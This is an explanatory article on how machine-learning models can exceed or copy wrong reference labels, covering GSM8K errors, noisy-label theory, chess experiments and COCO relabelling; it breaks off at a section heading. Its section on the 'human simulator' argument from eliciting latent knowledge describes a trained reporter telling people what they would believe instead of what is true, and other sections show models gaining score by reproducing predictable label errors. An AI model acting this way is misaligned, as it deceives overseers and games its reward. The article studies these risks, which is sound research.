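# Training models to exceed their reference labels without being punished for it

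## Reference labels, true answers and how a model comes to beat its labels

Developers usually train and test machine-learning models on examples with stored answers. Many of these answers come from people and others from weaker models, and some are wrong. A model that becomes good enough at its task will therefore be right in some cases where the stored answer is wrong, and a score based on agreement with the stored answers will count those cases as mistakes.

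GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, has the wrong answer to a problem about two basketball games. Sasha scores 14 points in the first game, and Julie scores 4 fewer, which makes 10. In the second game Sasha scores 6 fewer points than Julie's 10, which makes 4. Sasha's total is 18, but GSM8K gives the answer as 14. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the same wrong answer in a multiple-choice version of the dataset. The builders of that version had copied the answer from GSM8K, so a model that picks 18 is marked wrong.

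### Terms

In the Sasha problem, 14 is the *reference label*, the stored answer that a model's output is compared with during training or scoring. The *true answer* is 18, the correct answer whether or not anyone has recorded it. A *label error* occurs when the two differ. A *correct deviation* is a correct model output that differs from the reference label.

The *grader* is the person, program or model that turns an output into a score or reward. Developer documentation from OpenAI, for evaluation and fine-tuning workflows whose graders the company is now phasing out, describes graders that compare a reference answer with the model's answer and return a number from 0 to 1. Some look for an identical string or measure the similarity of two texts; others run code or use a second model as the judge. A grader commits a *false rejection* when it refuses credit to a correct output, and a *false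 acceptance* when it awards credit to an incorrect one. For a grader that checks agreement with the label and nothing else, there are four cases:

| | Reference label right | Reference label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Output matches the label and earns credit | Correct deviation; no credit (false rejection) |
| Model wrong | Output differs from the label; no credit | Credit if the output repeats the label's error (false acceptance); no credit if it is wrong in another way |

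The cases in the right-hand column are much more common in some datasets than in others. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key. It found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. The count is a minimum, because this method misses any label error that o3 reproduced. For real-world datasets in general, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported error rates between 8.0% and 38.5%.

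A model can disagree with a label even when the label isn't wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates wrong answer keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". Another GSM8K problem is ambiguous, with two answers that are not plainly wrong. A carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour, "and each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key is $75, which counts the two later hours at $30 each. If the price doubles every hour, the total is $105, and Land and Bikel report that 107 of 134 models chose that reading.

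Labels also reflect *labelling conventions*, which are rules about what annotators should label, such as ignoring distant objects. ImageNet, a large photograph collection used to test image classifiers, gives each photograph exactly one label, even when it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard together. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that models learn these conventions. On photographs labelled "desktop computer", a random guess among the valid descriptions would match the label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models of the day matched it 71.1% of the time. A model that answered "monitor" would have departed from the convention without correcting an error.

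### Training by imitation and training by reward

Training by imitation adjusts a model until its outputs resemble the reference labels. In the notation of Song and colleagues, training minimizes the average loss (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, ỹᵢ is the reference label and ℓ measures the mismatch. The formula does not include the true answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. On the Sasha problem, where the label is 14, a model with 90% of its probability on 18 and 5% on 14 incurs a penalty of about 3.0, while a model with 90% on 14 incurs about 0.1. Each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which here shifts probability towards 14.

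In training by reward, the model generates several complete answers to a question, called *rollouts*, a grader scores each one, and the update makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely. When the grader is an automatic check against an answer key or a test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method cannot lift a model from a 0% success rate, because there must be some successes to favour. The same is true when the key is wrong. If every rollout on the Sasha problem ends in 18, all of them score zero and the update has none to favour. Once a rollout happens to end in 14, the key's answer, the update favours it.

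So both methods push the model towards the label on each example. Whether reproducing wrong labels is also the best overall strategy depends on how predictable the errors are. Models trained in these ways still become more accurate than their labels, through three separate mechanisms that often work together.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), such gains require that each voter does better than chance and that the voters' errors are not highly correlated. If three independent annotators are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2%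 of the time, less often than any one of them.

A model can get much the same benefit even if each example has only one label. Suppose each question in a large set of similar questions is answered once, by a different annotator. About 80% of the labels are right, and nothing in the questions predicts which labels are wrong. The model then reaches the lowest loss by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.8 on every question. If it outputs its most probable answer, it is right on nearly all the questions, including those with wrong labels.

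The argument holds only for *random label errors*, which the model cannot predict from the input. A *predictable label error* follows a pattern that the model can learn from the input, so the most probable label may itself be wrong.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, measured how far random label errors can cancel out. They took the MNIST set of handwritten digits and replaced a share of the training labels with other digits chosen at random. They did this once, before training began, so repeated passes over the data could not average the errors away. Their best network misread 1.01% of the test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. The network could still read most digits at 80% because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits. Among the images of any given digit, each wrong digit got about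 9% of the labels, while the right one got 20%. If the same 80% had all gone to a single wrong digit, that digit would have outnumbered the right one.

These results affect how to spend a labelling budget. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that labelling many examples once works better than labelling fewer examples several times if worker quality exceeds a threshold. When each example has several labels, *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that training on the separate labels works better than training on the majority vote if the model suits the data. Training on the majority vote is more robust when the model does not suit the data, but it makes the model learn more slowly and its stated probabilities less reliable. A *soft label*, which gives probabilities over the possible answers instead of one answer, also preserves the split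 among annotators.

### The chess experiment and later work on its conditions

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested cancellation on human chess games. An earlier chess model, Maia 1, prompted the work. It had trained only on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 but played at around 1500 (Zhang and Malach, 2024, *Transcendence*). The team trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, drawn from a pool of about one billion. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves, and received no board, rules or reward for good play. To rate each network, the team had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

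The result depended on *temperature*, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable move. At temperature 1, a network picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not play above its ceiling.

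A short proof shows that low temperature was necessary in the idealized setting. If each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfectly fitted model reproduces the average of the players' move probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature toward zero makes the model choose the move with the highest average probability, which works like a vote among the players. In the actual games, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and much of the gain came from a small number of positions. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and blundering at different moments.

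Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity, since stronger players' moves vary less. Their measurements show less variety at each higher ceiling, but they cover only three datasets and positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame, so the explanation is plausible but not established. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

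Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later specified the conditions more precisely in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a network of fictional facts and simulated experts who each held some true facts and some false ones, then trained language models on paragraphs generated from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and who erred independently, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy fell to roughly that of a single expert.

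Their second experiment dropped the independence of errors, because people who know little about a subject often share the same misconception. Voting cannot repair that. The model can still come out ahead if experts write more about what they know, since the right answers then make up a larger share of the training text on each topic. For two experts, a and b, the requirement is that

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

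where r is an expert's expected score on an input and g is the probability that the expert supplied that input. In words, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes about it. With enough specialists the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each of them knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Models, like people, can make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a dataset labelled by such a panel, few of the errors would cancel out.

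### Knowledge from pretraining

The chess networks had only game records to learn from. A language model is usually pretrained on a very large body of text before it is trained on labelled examples, and it may already be able to produce the right answers. In that case the labels mainly indicate which task the developer wants done, and a modest number of wrong ones need not do much damage.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) offers evidence that a model can have the ability before it is given the labels. Its method fine-tunes a model only on labels that the model generated itself. On GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, this worked as well as training on the datasets' trusted labels. On Alpaca, a dataset of responses to instructions, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The Alpaca result is relevant here because the human labels held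 the model below what it could already do. It does not show how much of the ability would survive training on labels that are consistently wrong. Experiments with strong models and weaker supervisors test that more directly.

### Rules that carry over from good labels to bad ones

Most GSM8K answer keys are right. A model trained on the correctly labelled problems learns a procedure for tracking quantities through a story, and that procedure gives 18 for the Sasha problem. To output 14, the model would have to memorize the problem as an exception or adopt a different rule, which would lower its score on other problems.

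*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) formalizes this effect as "pseudolabel correction", in which a model fitted to partly wrong labels makes fewer errors than the labels contain. The theorem requires that wrongly labelled cases have enough close neighbours among the correctly labelled ones, and that the model treats close neighbours alike. A model that is right on the correctly labelled cases is then also right on their wrongly labelled neighbours. A simple version of the bound sets the neighbourhood constant to 1 and assumes that the model treats all neighbours alike. If α is the share of wrong labels and d is the share of labels the model disagrees with, the model's true error rate is at most (d − α)/(1 − 2α). For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 25% of them, it is wrong on at most 8.3% of cases.

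*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes a stronger model's ability to beat its labels to "overlap" examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the weaker labeller can use and a harder pattern that only the stronger model can learn. The labeller uses the simple pattern to label these examples correctly, and the stronger model learns the harder pattern from them. It can then apply the harder pattern to examples where the simple one is missing.

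Memorization limits how far a model can beat its labels. Song and colleagues note that a deep network can fit an entire training set whatever proportion of the labels is corrupted, and that it then does poorly on new data. A network that has memorized every wrong label is no more accurate than its labels on those examples.

Carrying a rule over can also produce answers that none of the labellers had. Abreu and colleagues tested the model on questions that required combining two facts, when no simulated expert knew both. The model reached 34% accuracy, against 20% for a shortcut based on simple statistics of the data. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

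### The ceiling that label errors put on a score

A model that always gave the true answer would still lose a mark for every label error, so its score would equal the accuracy of the labels. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of those errors.

Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, estimated such a ceiling for a dataset of pauses in Tamil telephone calls, where the task is to decide whether the speaker has finished. A rule based on the structure of the call and an AI model that listened to the audio each judged every clip, and the model supplied the final label. Checked against a human listener, the labels were 99.3% accurate where the rule and the model agreed (62.3% of the test set) and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed, for a weighted average of 97.1%. This estimate is based on 197 clips and one listener, who turned out to be wrong on three clips that all seven AI labellers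 under comparison had labelled correctly. The best detector scored 86.13%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score.

By 2020, several ImageNet models were more accurate than their original labels when both were judged against new labels collected by Beyer and colleagues. Five annotators judged each labelling task, and a photograph could have several correct labels. Where a recent model and the original label disagreed and only one was right, the model was right more often. The team kept the original label without review wherever all the models that proposed candidate labels agreed with it, so the new set kept any errors those models shared with the old labels.

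## When matching wrong labels pays better than being right

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. A share *a* of its labels are right, and a model is right on a share *m* of the questions. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the model can match a label in two ways. Both are right on a share am of the questions. Both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − m), and they then agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The measured score is therefore

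score = am + (1 − a)(1 − m).

If the labels are 90% accurate, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A perfect model scores 0.90, while a model that copies every label scores 1.00, although it is right on only 90% of the questions. The formula does not apply to the copying model because its errors are exactly the label errors.

### Independent errors compress the scale

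The same formula can be written as (1 − a) + (2a − 1)m. With 90% accurate labels, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score, so models' scores are closer together than their true accuracies. A more accurate model still scores higher as long as more than half the labels are right. If exactly half are right, every model scores 0.50, and if fewer are right, the more accurate model scores lower.

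Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for more than two possible answers. If there are c possible answers, a share η of the labels are wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other answers, a model with true error rate R has a measured error rate of R(1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η. They trained a network on MNIST digits with 36% of the labels wrong and plotted its measured accuracy against its true accuracy after each pass through the data. The points lay almost exactly on the predicted line, where each extra point of true accuracy raises measured accuracy by 0.6 points. The formula also implies that, with ten possible answers, more accurate models still score higher as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

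Imperfect labels can be good enough for choosing between models. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that a developer who wants to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers should spend a fixed budget on labeling many examples once each. Collecting several labels per example and taking the majority gives cleaner labels but a less reliable comparison.

Toner and Storkey prove, however, that the order of models is guaranteed to be preserved for every set of models and every dataset only when errors are spread evenly. In one of their tests, 42% of the labels in each class were replaced by a single wrong class. Choosing a decision tree's depth by its score on these labels gave a true accuracy 18% below the best available. A neural network trained on the same data did much better, with measured and true accuracy peaking at almost the same point in training. Across ten datasets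 and six loss functions, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training a network worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of settings. The theory did not predict this, and Toner and Storkey say they cannot yet fully explain it.

Wrong labels most affect comparisons between models with similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the task of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, argues that when leading systems score within a point of one another, a few percent of wrong labels begin to determine their ranking.

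### Predictable errors change the best strategy

If a model receives a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, its expected reward for an answer is the probability that the label is that answer. It therefore maximizes expected reward by giving the most probable label for each input. Giving the true answer is the best strategy only when that answer is also the most probable label.

Toner and Storkey call label errors "class-preserving" when they leave the most probable answer unchanged on every input. In their counterexample, annotators of a set of animal photographs label wolves as dogs more often than as wolves. A model that maximizes its score on that set will call wolves dogs, even if it can tell the two apart.

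Two hypothetical datasets each contain 100 yes-or-no cases, ten of them labeled wrong. In the first, the errors are random. In the second, the ten cases are all of a type that the model can recognize and that annotators always label wrong.

| Model's strategy | Truly correct answers | Expected score with random errors | Score with predictable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer every time | 100 | 90 | 90 |
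| Gives the wrong answer on the ten cases of that type | 90 | 82 | 100 |
| Does the same and also misjudges five ordinary cases | 85 | 78 | 95 |

If the label errors are random, each wrong answer lowers the model's score by 0.8 points on average. But if the errors are predictable, a model can gain ten points by matching the wrong labels on the ten mislabeled cases. The model in the last row scores higher than a perfect one even though it is wrong 15 times.

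Matching wrong labels can score better even if annotators don't get every case of that type wrong. If they get 60% of those ten cases wrong, the truthful model scores 94, and a model that always gives the annotators' usual wrong answer scores 96. That model gains two points in score but loses ten points of true accuracy. If annotators get only 40% wrong, the truthful model scores 96 and the other model scores 94. For yes-or-no questions, giving the wrong answer scores better once annotators are wrong more than half the time.

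Whether an error is predictable depends on the model as well as on the labels. If ten of 100 similar cases are mislabeled, and all ten are of one type, a model that cannot recognize that type earns the most reward by answering every case correctly. A more capable model that recognizes the type can earn more by reproducing the errors.

Whether a model learns the errors in its labels may depend partly on its inputs. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, examined flood maps that annotators had drawn from satellite images. Where cloud hid the ground, the annotators marked no flooding, even if there was water underneath. A model trained on data from a 2023 flood in Emilia-Romagna still correctly predicted flooding under the clouds. Its measured precision, the share of its predicted flooding that was also marked in the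 labels, was only 0.52. Randall and Heisenberg attribute the correct predictions to deep learning's robustness to unreliable labels. The model's inputs, such as rainfall and terrain, may also have helped, because they would give little indication of where clouds had blocked the annotators' view. A model that also received the satellite image could have learned to mark cloudy areas as dry.

### Signs of copied errors in benchmark scores

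RVL-CDIP is a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, so a model that always gave the right category would score about 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels. Even if every disagreement fell on a wrong label, the model would still reproduce about 89% of the wrong labels, assuming the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection.

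The audit also found duplicate documents and identification codes in the data, and removing either lowers measured accuracy. Both may help models predict the stored label without identifying the document's type. Whatever the cause, independent errors cannot produce such a score.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that label errors can both penalize correct answers and reward wrong ones. It examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of photographs that earlier models tended to get wrong. Adding corrected answers raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, because about half of its apparent errors were on images for which the benchmark had no correct answer. This scoring still gave credit for matching the wrong original labels. In a comparison that removed that credit, 26% of the model's apparent errors turned out to be correct, but 13% of its apparent successes turned out to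 be wrong because it had named things that were not in the picture. Its score rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The models' rankings changed less than their accuracies.

Label errors can also come from how developers build a benchmark. Land and Bikel found examples in RM-Bench, which tests models that score other models' answers. Its developers insert a flaw into one of two answers and label the other as better. In some pairs, the answer without the flaw is so short that the detailed, flawed answer may serve the user better. A model that learns to look for the inserted flaw will still match the label. When newer datasets inherit an error, as with the Sasha problem, a model that has learned the old answer can get credit for it repeatedly.

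### Random errors still lower stated confidence

Random errors in the labels don't change the best answer, but under log loss (also called cross-entropy loss), they change the best probability to assign to it.

Suppose a model is certain that the answer is yes, but 10% of labels are wrong at random. If it gives yes a probability of 0.99, its average penalty is 0.47. At 0.90, the penalty falls to its minimum of 0.33. At 1, a single wrong label makes the penalty infinite. Training therefore teaches the model to state 90% confidence in an answer it is certain of.

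The general rule is an equation from the survey by Song and colleagues. The probability of a label is the sum, over every possible true answer, of that answer's probability times the chance that it receives the label. For yes-or-no questions with random errors, this has the same form as the agreement formula. If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that should be 95% sure of an answer will give it a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. This predicts the label well but underestimates the chance that the answer is right.

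This matters when people act on the stated probability. A clinic that uses a model's answer only when its stated probability is at least 95% would never use this model's answers, however accurate the model became. A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation: (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95.

Predictable errors are worse. On the ten cases that annotators always get wrong, training with log loss makes the model give the wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence, so low confidence no longer serves as a warning.

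### What the labels alone can reveal

There are theoretical limits on how much a developer can learn about the pattern of errors by studying the labels more closely. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) consider errors whose frequency varies with both the input and the true answer. They prove that a learner with only noisy examples, however many, cannot guarantee an extra error rate smaller than an amount proportional to the average rate of label errors. To do better, the learner needs some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

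Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that if the chance of an error depends only on the input, a method that learns to classify optimally by the noisy labels also learns to classify optimally by the true ones. The most-probable-label argument reconciles this earlier result with Im and Grigas's, which seems to conflict with it. When an error is equally likely in either direction and has a less than 50% chance on every input, the more probable true answer is also the more probable label. Im and Grigas allow errors that don't meet these conditions.

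Label errors can make it impossible to identify the best classifier even when they depend only on the true answer. Suppose 30% of cases are truly yes, and 30% of the labels are yes. The labels might all be right. Or annotators might turn 35% of the true yeses into noes and 15% of the true noes into yeses, which also leaves 30% of the labels as yes. Now take inputs that are labeled yes 45% of the time. If the labels are all right, no is the better answer for them. If annotators made those errors, the true chance of yes is (0.45 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.35 − 0.15) = 60%, and yes is better. The labels are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which answer is better. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, when the error rates are unknown, noisy labels determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two answers and both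 are equally common.

A developer who knows the error rates can estimate overall accuracy but can't tell which predictions are wrong. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes". The paper defines *regret* as a case where a prediction seems right but is wrong, or seems wrong but is right. For a yes-or-no prediction judged against its label, this happens exactly when the label is wrong, so the expected regret on a case is the probability that its label is wrong, however good the model is.

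They tested this on five clinical datasets, treating the original labels as true and flipping 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. On a dataset for predicting deaths, with 40% flipped, a simple statistical model trained the ordinary way had a true error rate of 33.2%. A training method that corrects for the known rate of label errors reduced this to 19.4%, but regret was 19.5% under both methods. The correction made the model much more accurate on average without revealing which labels were wrong.

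A few errors can also cast doubt on many cases. When only 5% of positive labels were changed, more than half the cases in every dataset were open to regret, because any negative label might originally have been positive. Most of those labels were still right. In an example from the paper, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of those who have it. The test is then wrong for only 1% of all patients, but no patient with a negative result can be sure of being healthy.

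Nagaraj and colleagues estimate which cases are most suspect by generating many plausible corrections of the labels and training a model on each corrected set. A case is suspect if the models often disagree with its corrected labels. On one dataset, with 40% of positive labels changed, dropping the most suspect 20% of the training data reduced the error on clean test labels by 14.9% compared with a standard approach. The method requires a correct description of how the errors arise, which a developer lacks when the errors are predictable but undiscovered.

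### The human simulator argument

A capable model may be able to learn the pattern behind human mistakes by predicting what a person would conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the consequences using an imagined security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on the answers they give after watching the video.

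Now suppose a robber takes the diamond and alters the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To forecast that picture, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. The people watching see nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training might produce. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's computations imply about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that answer. The argument has five steps:

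1. The reference labels are human judgements, which depend on what people can observe and understand.
2. A capable model can predict those judgements.
3. Where the judgements are right, both reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss, so the training data cannot distinguish them.
4. Where the judgements are wrong, the human simulator matches the labels and the direct translator does not, so training favours the simulator.
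5. In use, the system will meet cases that people cannot judge correctly. The simulator will then report what people would believe, even when the predictor's computations show it to be false.

The most-probable-label argument also explains the preference for copying human mistakes. But the conclusion doesn't depend on mistakes in the training data. With perfect labels, the two reporters score the same, and the outcome depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

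One reply is that this bias may favour honesty. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so translating its result could be the easiest way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but do not want to rely on it. They look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can construct a believable failure. Their counterexamples therefore show that a proposal could fail, but not that it is likely to.

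Another option is to improve the labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get those cases wrong, but training could then favour one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would still fail on a trick that relies on physics no one understands. AI assistance could extend human understanding, but perhaps less efficiently than training extends the predictor's.

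Developers could also penalize the simulator for its complexity, since it must contain a model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the mapping may grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, the translator might need a very complicated mapping to report how many people are in it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they also describe cases in which the simulator still needs less computation.

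The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, then invited other solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and describes counterexamples to the main families. In one proposal's example, the robber raises a false picture in front of the camera faster and faster. Once the movement is too quick for the camera to catch, the simulator's answer changes abruptly, although the events have barely changed. Training could penalize such jumps. But the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses the meaning with almost no change in form. In that case, the direct translator's answers would also jump.

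Christiano and colleagues think mistakes in the labels are easier to deal with than the tie. Training could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong, and a second model could point out reasons for doubt before they decide. Developers could recheck or discard the few examples that most strongly push the reporter towards simulation. If the inductive bias already favours the translator, a small number of errors need not overturn it. But the margin for error could be very small. They discuss error rates as low as one in a billion for a training set of a billion examples.

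The argument also leaves open how far training moves a model towards the strategy with the lowest loss. Training adjusts the model step by step and may stop well before the model fully simulates the grader. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes and how much noisy rewards change them. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

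## Correct detections scored as errors in object detection

An object detector lists the objects in a photograph, giving each a position, a class such as "apple" and a confidence. Annotators have to find every object themselves, and they overlook many. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) gives an example from COCO, the standard dataset for testing detectors, in which the annotators missed a fire hydrant that a detector found with a confidence of 0.998. That detection counts as a mistake when scored against COCO's labels. Researchers have since relabelled COCO and several other datasets and scored the same detectors on the old and new labels, so the effect of such errors can be measured.

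### Boxes, masks and average precision

A detector gives an object's position as a *bounding box*, a rectangle drawn tightly around it, or as a *mask*, the set of pixels it covers. To compare a detection with a labelled object, the scoring program computes their *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A detection is a *true positive* if its class agrees with the label and the IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Each labelled object can match only one detection, and a detection with no match is a *false positive*.

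*Precision* is the share of detections that match a labelled object, and *recall* is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. *Average precision* (AP) combines the two. For each class, the program sorts the detections from all photographs by confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall after each one. It then averages precision over all levels of recall, using at each level the best precision at that recall or higher. Levels that the detector never reaches count as zero. COCO's version averages AP over 80 classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

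### Five apples, three labels

Suppose a photograph shows five apples and the annotators labelled three. Detector A finds all five, and detector B finds only the labelled three. All the boxes fit well.

| Detector | Labels used | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finds all five | Three apples | 60% | 100% | 60 to 100 |
| B, finds the labelled three | Three apples | 100% | 100% | 100 |
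| A, finds all five | Five apples | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| B, finds the labelled three | Five apples | 100% | 60% | 60 |

With three labels, A's AP depends on its confidence in the two unlabelled apples. If it is most confident about those two, they rank first and its AP is 60. If it is least confident about them, they rank after all three matches and its AP stays at 100. Ranking them last in their own photograph protects the score less on a full dataset, because the list covers every photograph. They may still rank above labelled apples from other photographs and lower the precision there.

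Relabelling can also lower the score of a detector that had found some of the unlabelled objects. Detector C finds the three labelled apples and one of the others. With three labels, its AP is 75 if the extra apple is ranked first and 100 if it is ranked last. With five labels, its AP is 80, because C gets credit for the extra apple but loses recall for the one it missed.

### How missing labels affect training

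During training, a detector classifies many candidate regions in each photograph. Regions that match no labelled object normally serve as examples of background. If a photograph contains an unlabelled apple, training therefore pushes the detector to classify similar apples as background.

If annotators mostly skip small or crowded apples, the omissions are predictable label errors, and the detector can learn to skip those apples too. If annotators leave 60% of distant apples unlabelled, for example, a detector that fits the labels well will give a distant apple a confidence of about 40%. Many detection libraries discard detections below 50% confidence by default, so the user would never see that detection.

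### Refined masks for COCO

COCO's annotators outlined each object by clicking points around its edge, so the outlines are made of straight lines. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so a mask for a pair of scissors covers the openings in the handles. Some masks also cover whatever stands in front of an object, while others leave it out.

*Segment Anything* reported that people consistently rated the masks from its general model for outlining objects as better than those from ViTDet, a detector trained on COCO, even though ViTDet scored higher on COCO. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) cited this result in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* as one of their reasons for building COCO-ReM, a version of COCO with refined masks.

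They used Segment Anything to redraw the masks. For each object, they gave it a box around the old mask, enlarged by a random amount of up to 10 pixels. They then picked two random points where its output differed from the old mask and gave it those points, labeled as inside or outside the object according to the old mask. They repeated the procedure ten times and decided each pixel by majority vote. Six classes, including beds, bowls and scissors, produced many poor masks, so for these they supplied only the box.

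The team inspected every refined mask in the validation set, which is used for testing, and corrected nearly 900 by manually giving Segment Anything more points. They also added objects, taking 6,135 masks from LVIS, a more exhaustive set of labels for the same photographs, and accepting 1,056 of about 2,500 more proposed by detectors trained on LVIS. After they replaced old masks and removed duplicates, the validation set had grown from 36,781 objects to 40,689.

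Singh and colleagues then scored fifty existing detectors, all trained on the old masks. Every one scored higher on COCO-ReM than on COCO. The gains tended to be larger for recent, stronger detectors. The leading one, a version of OneFormer, gained 7.7 points.

For four strong detectors, the gain came mostly at strict IoU thresholds. Their scores hardly changed at 0.5, but rose by an average of 5.8 points at 0.75 and 15.9 at 0.9. The detectors had already found most of these objects, and the coarse reference outlines had kept accurate masks from reaching a high overlap. Refining the existing masks raised the detectors' average AP from 49.6 to 57.3. Adding the LVIS objects then lowered it to 55.6.

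The rankings also changed. *Query-based* detectors, such as OneFormer and Mask2Former, gained much more than ViTDet, which is *region-based*. A region-based detector predicts a box and then a mask inside it. A query-based detector starts from a set of vectors and uses each to gather information from the image and produce a mask. A large version of Mask2Former overtook a large version of ViTDet, and its masks are visibly sharper in the team's examples.

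Scores fell in 11 of the 80 classes, including bowls, dining tables and scissors. Like the old masks, the detectors often filled in the handles of scissors and included objects on top of tables as part of the table. The filled handles are clearly a predictable label error that the models had learned to reproduce. The table masks are partly a matter of convention, since Singh and colleagues consider it valid either to cover the objects in front or to go around them, as long as a dataset is consistent.

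New ViTDet models trained on refined masks did about as well as models three times their size trained on the old masks. The masks in the much larger training set were refined using only the automatic steps.

### Whether the refined masks favour similar models

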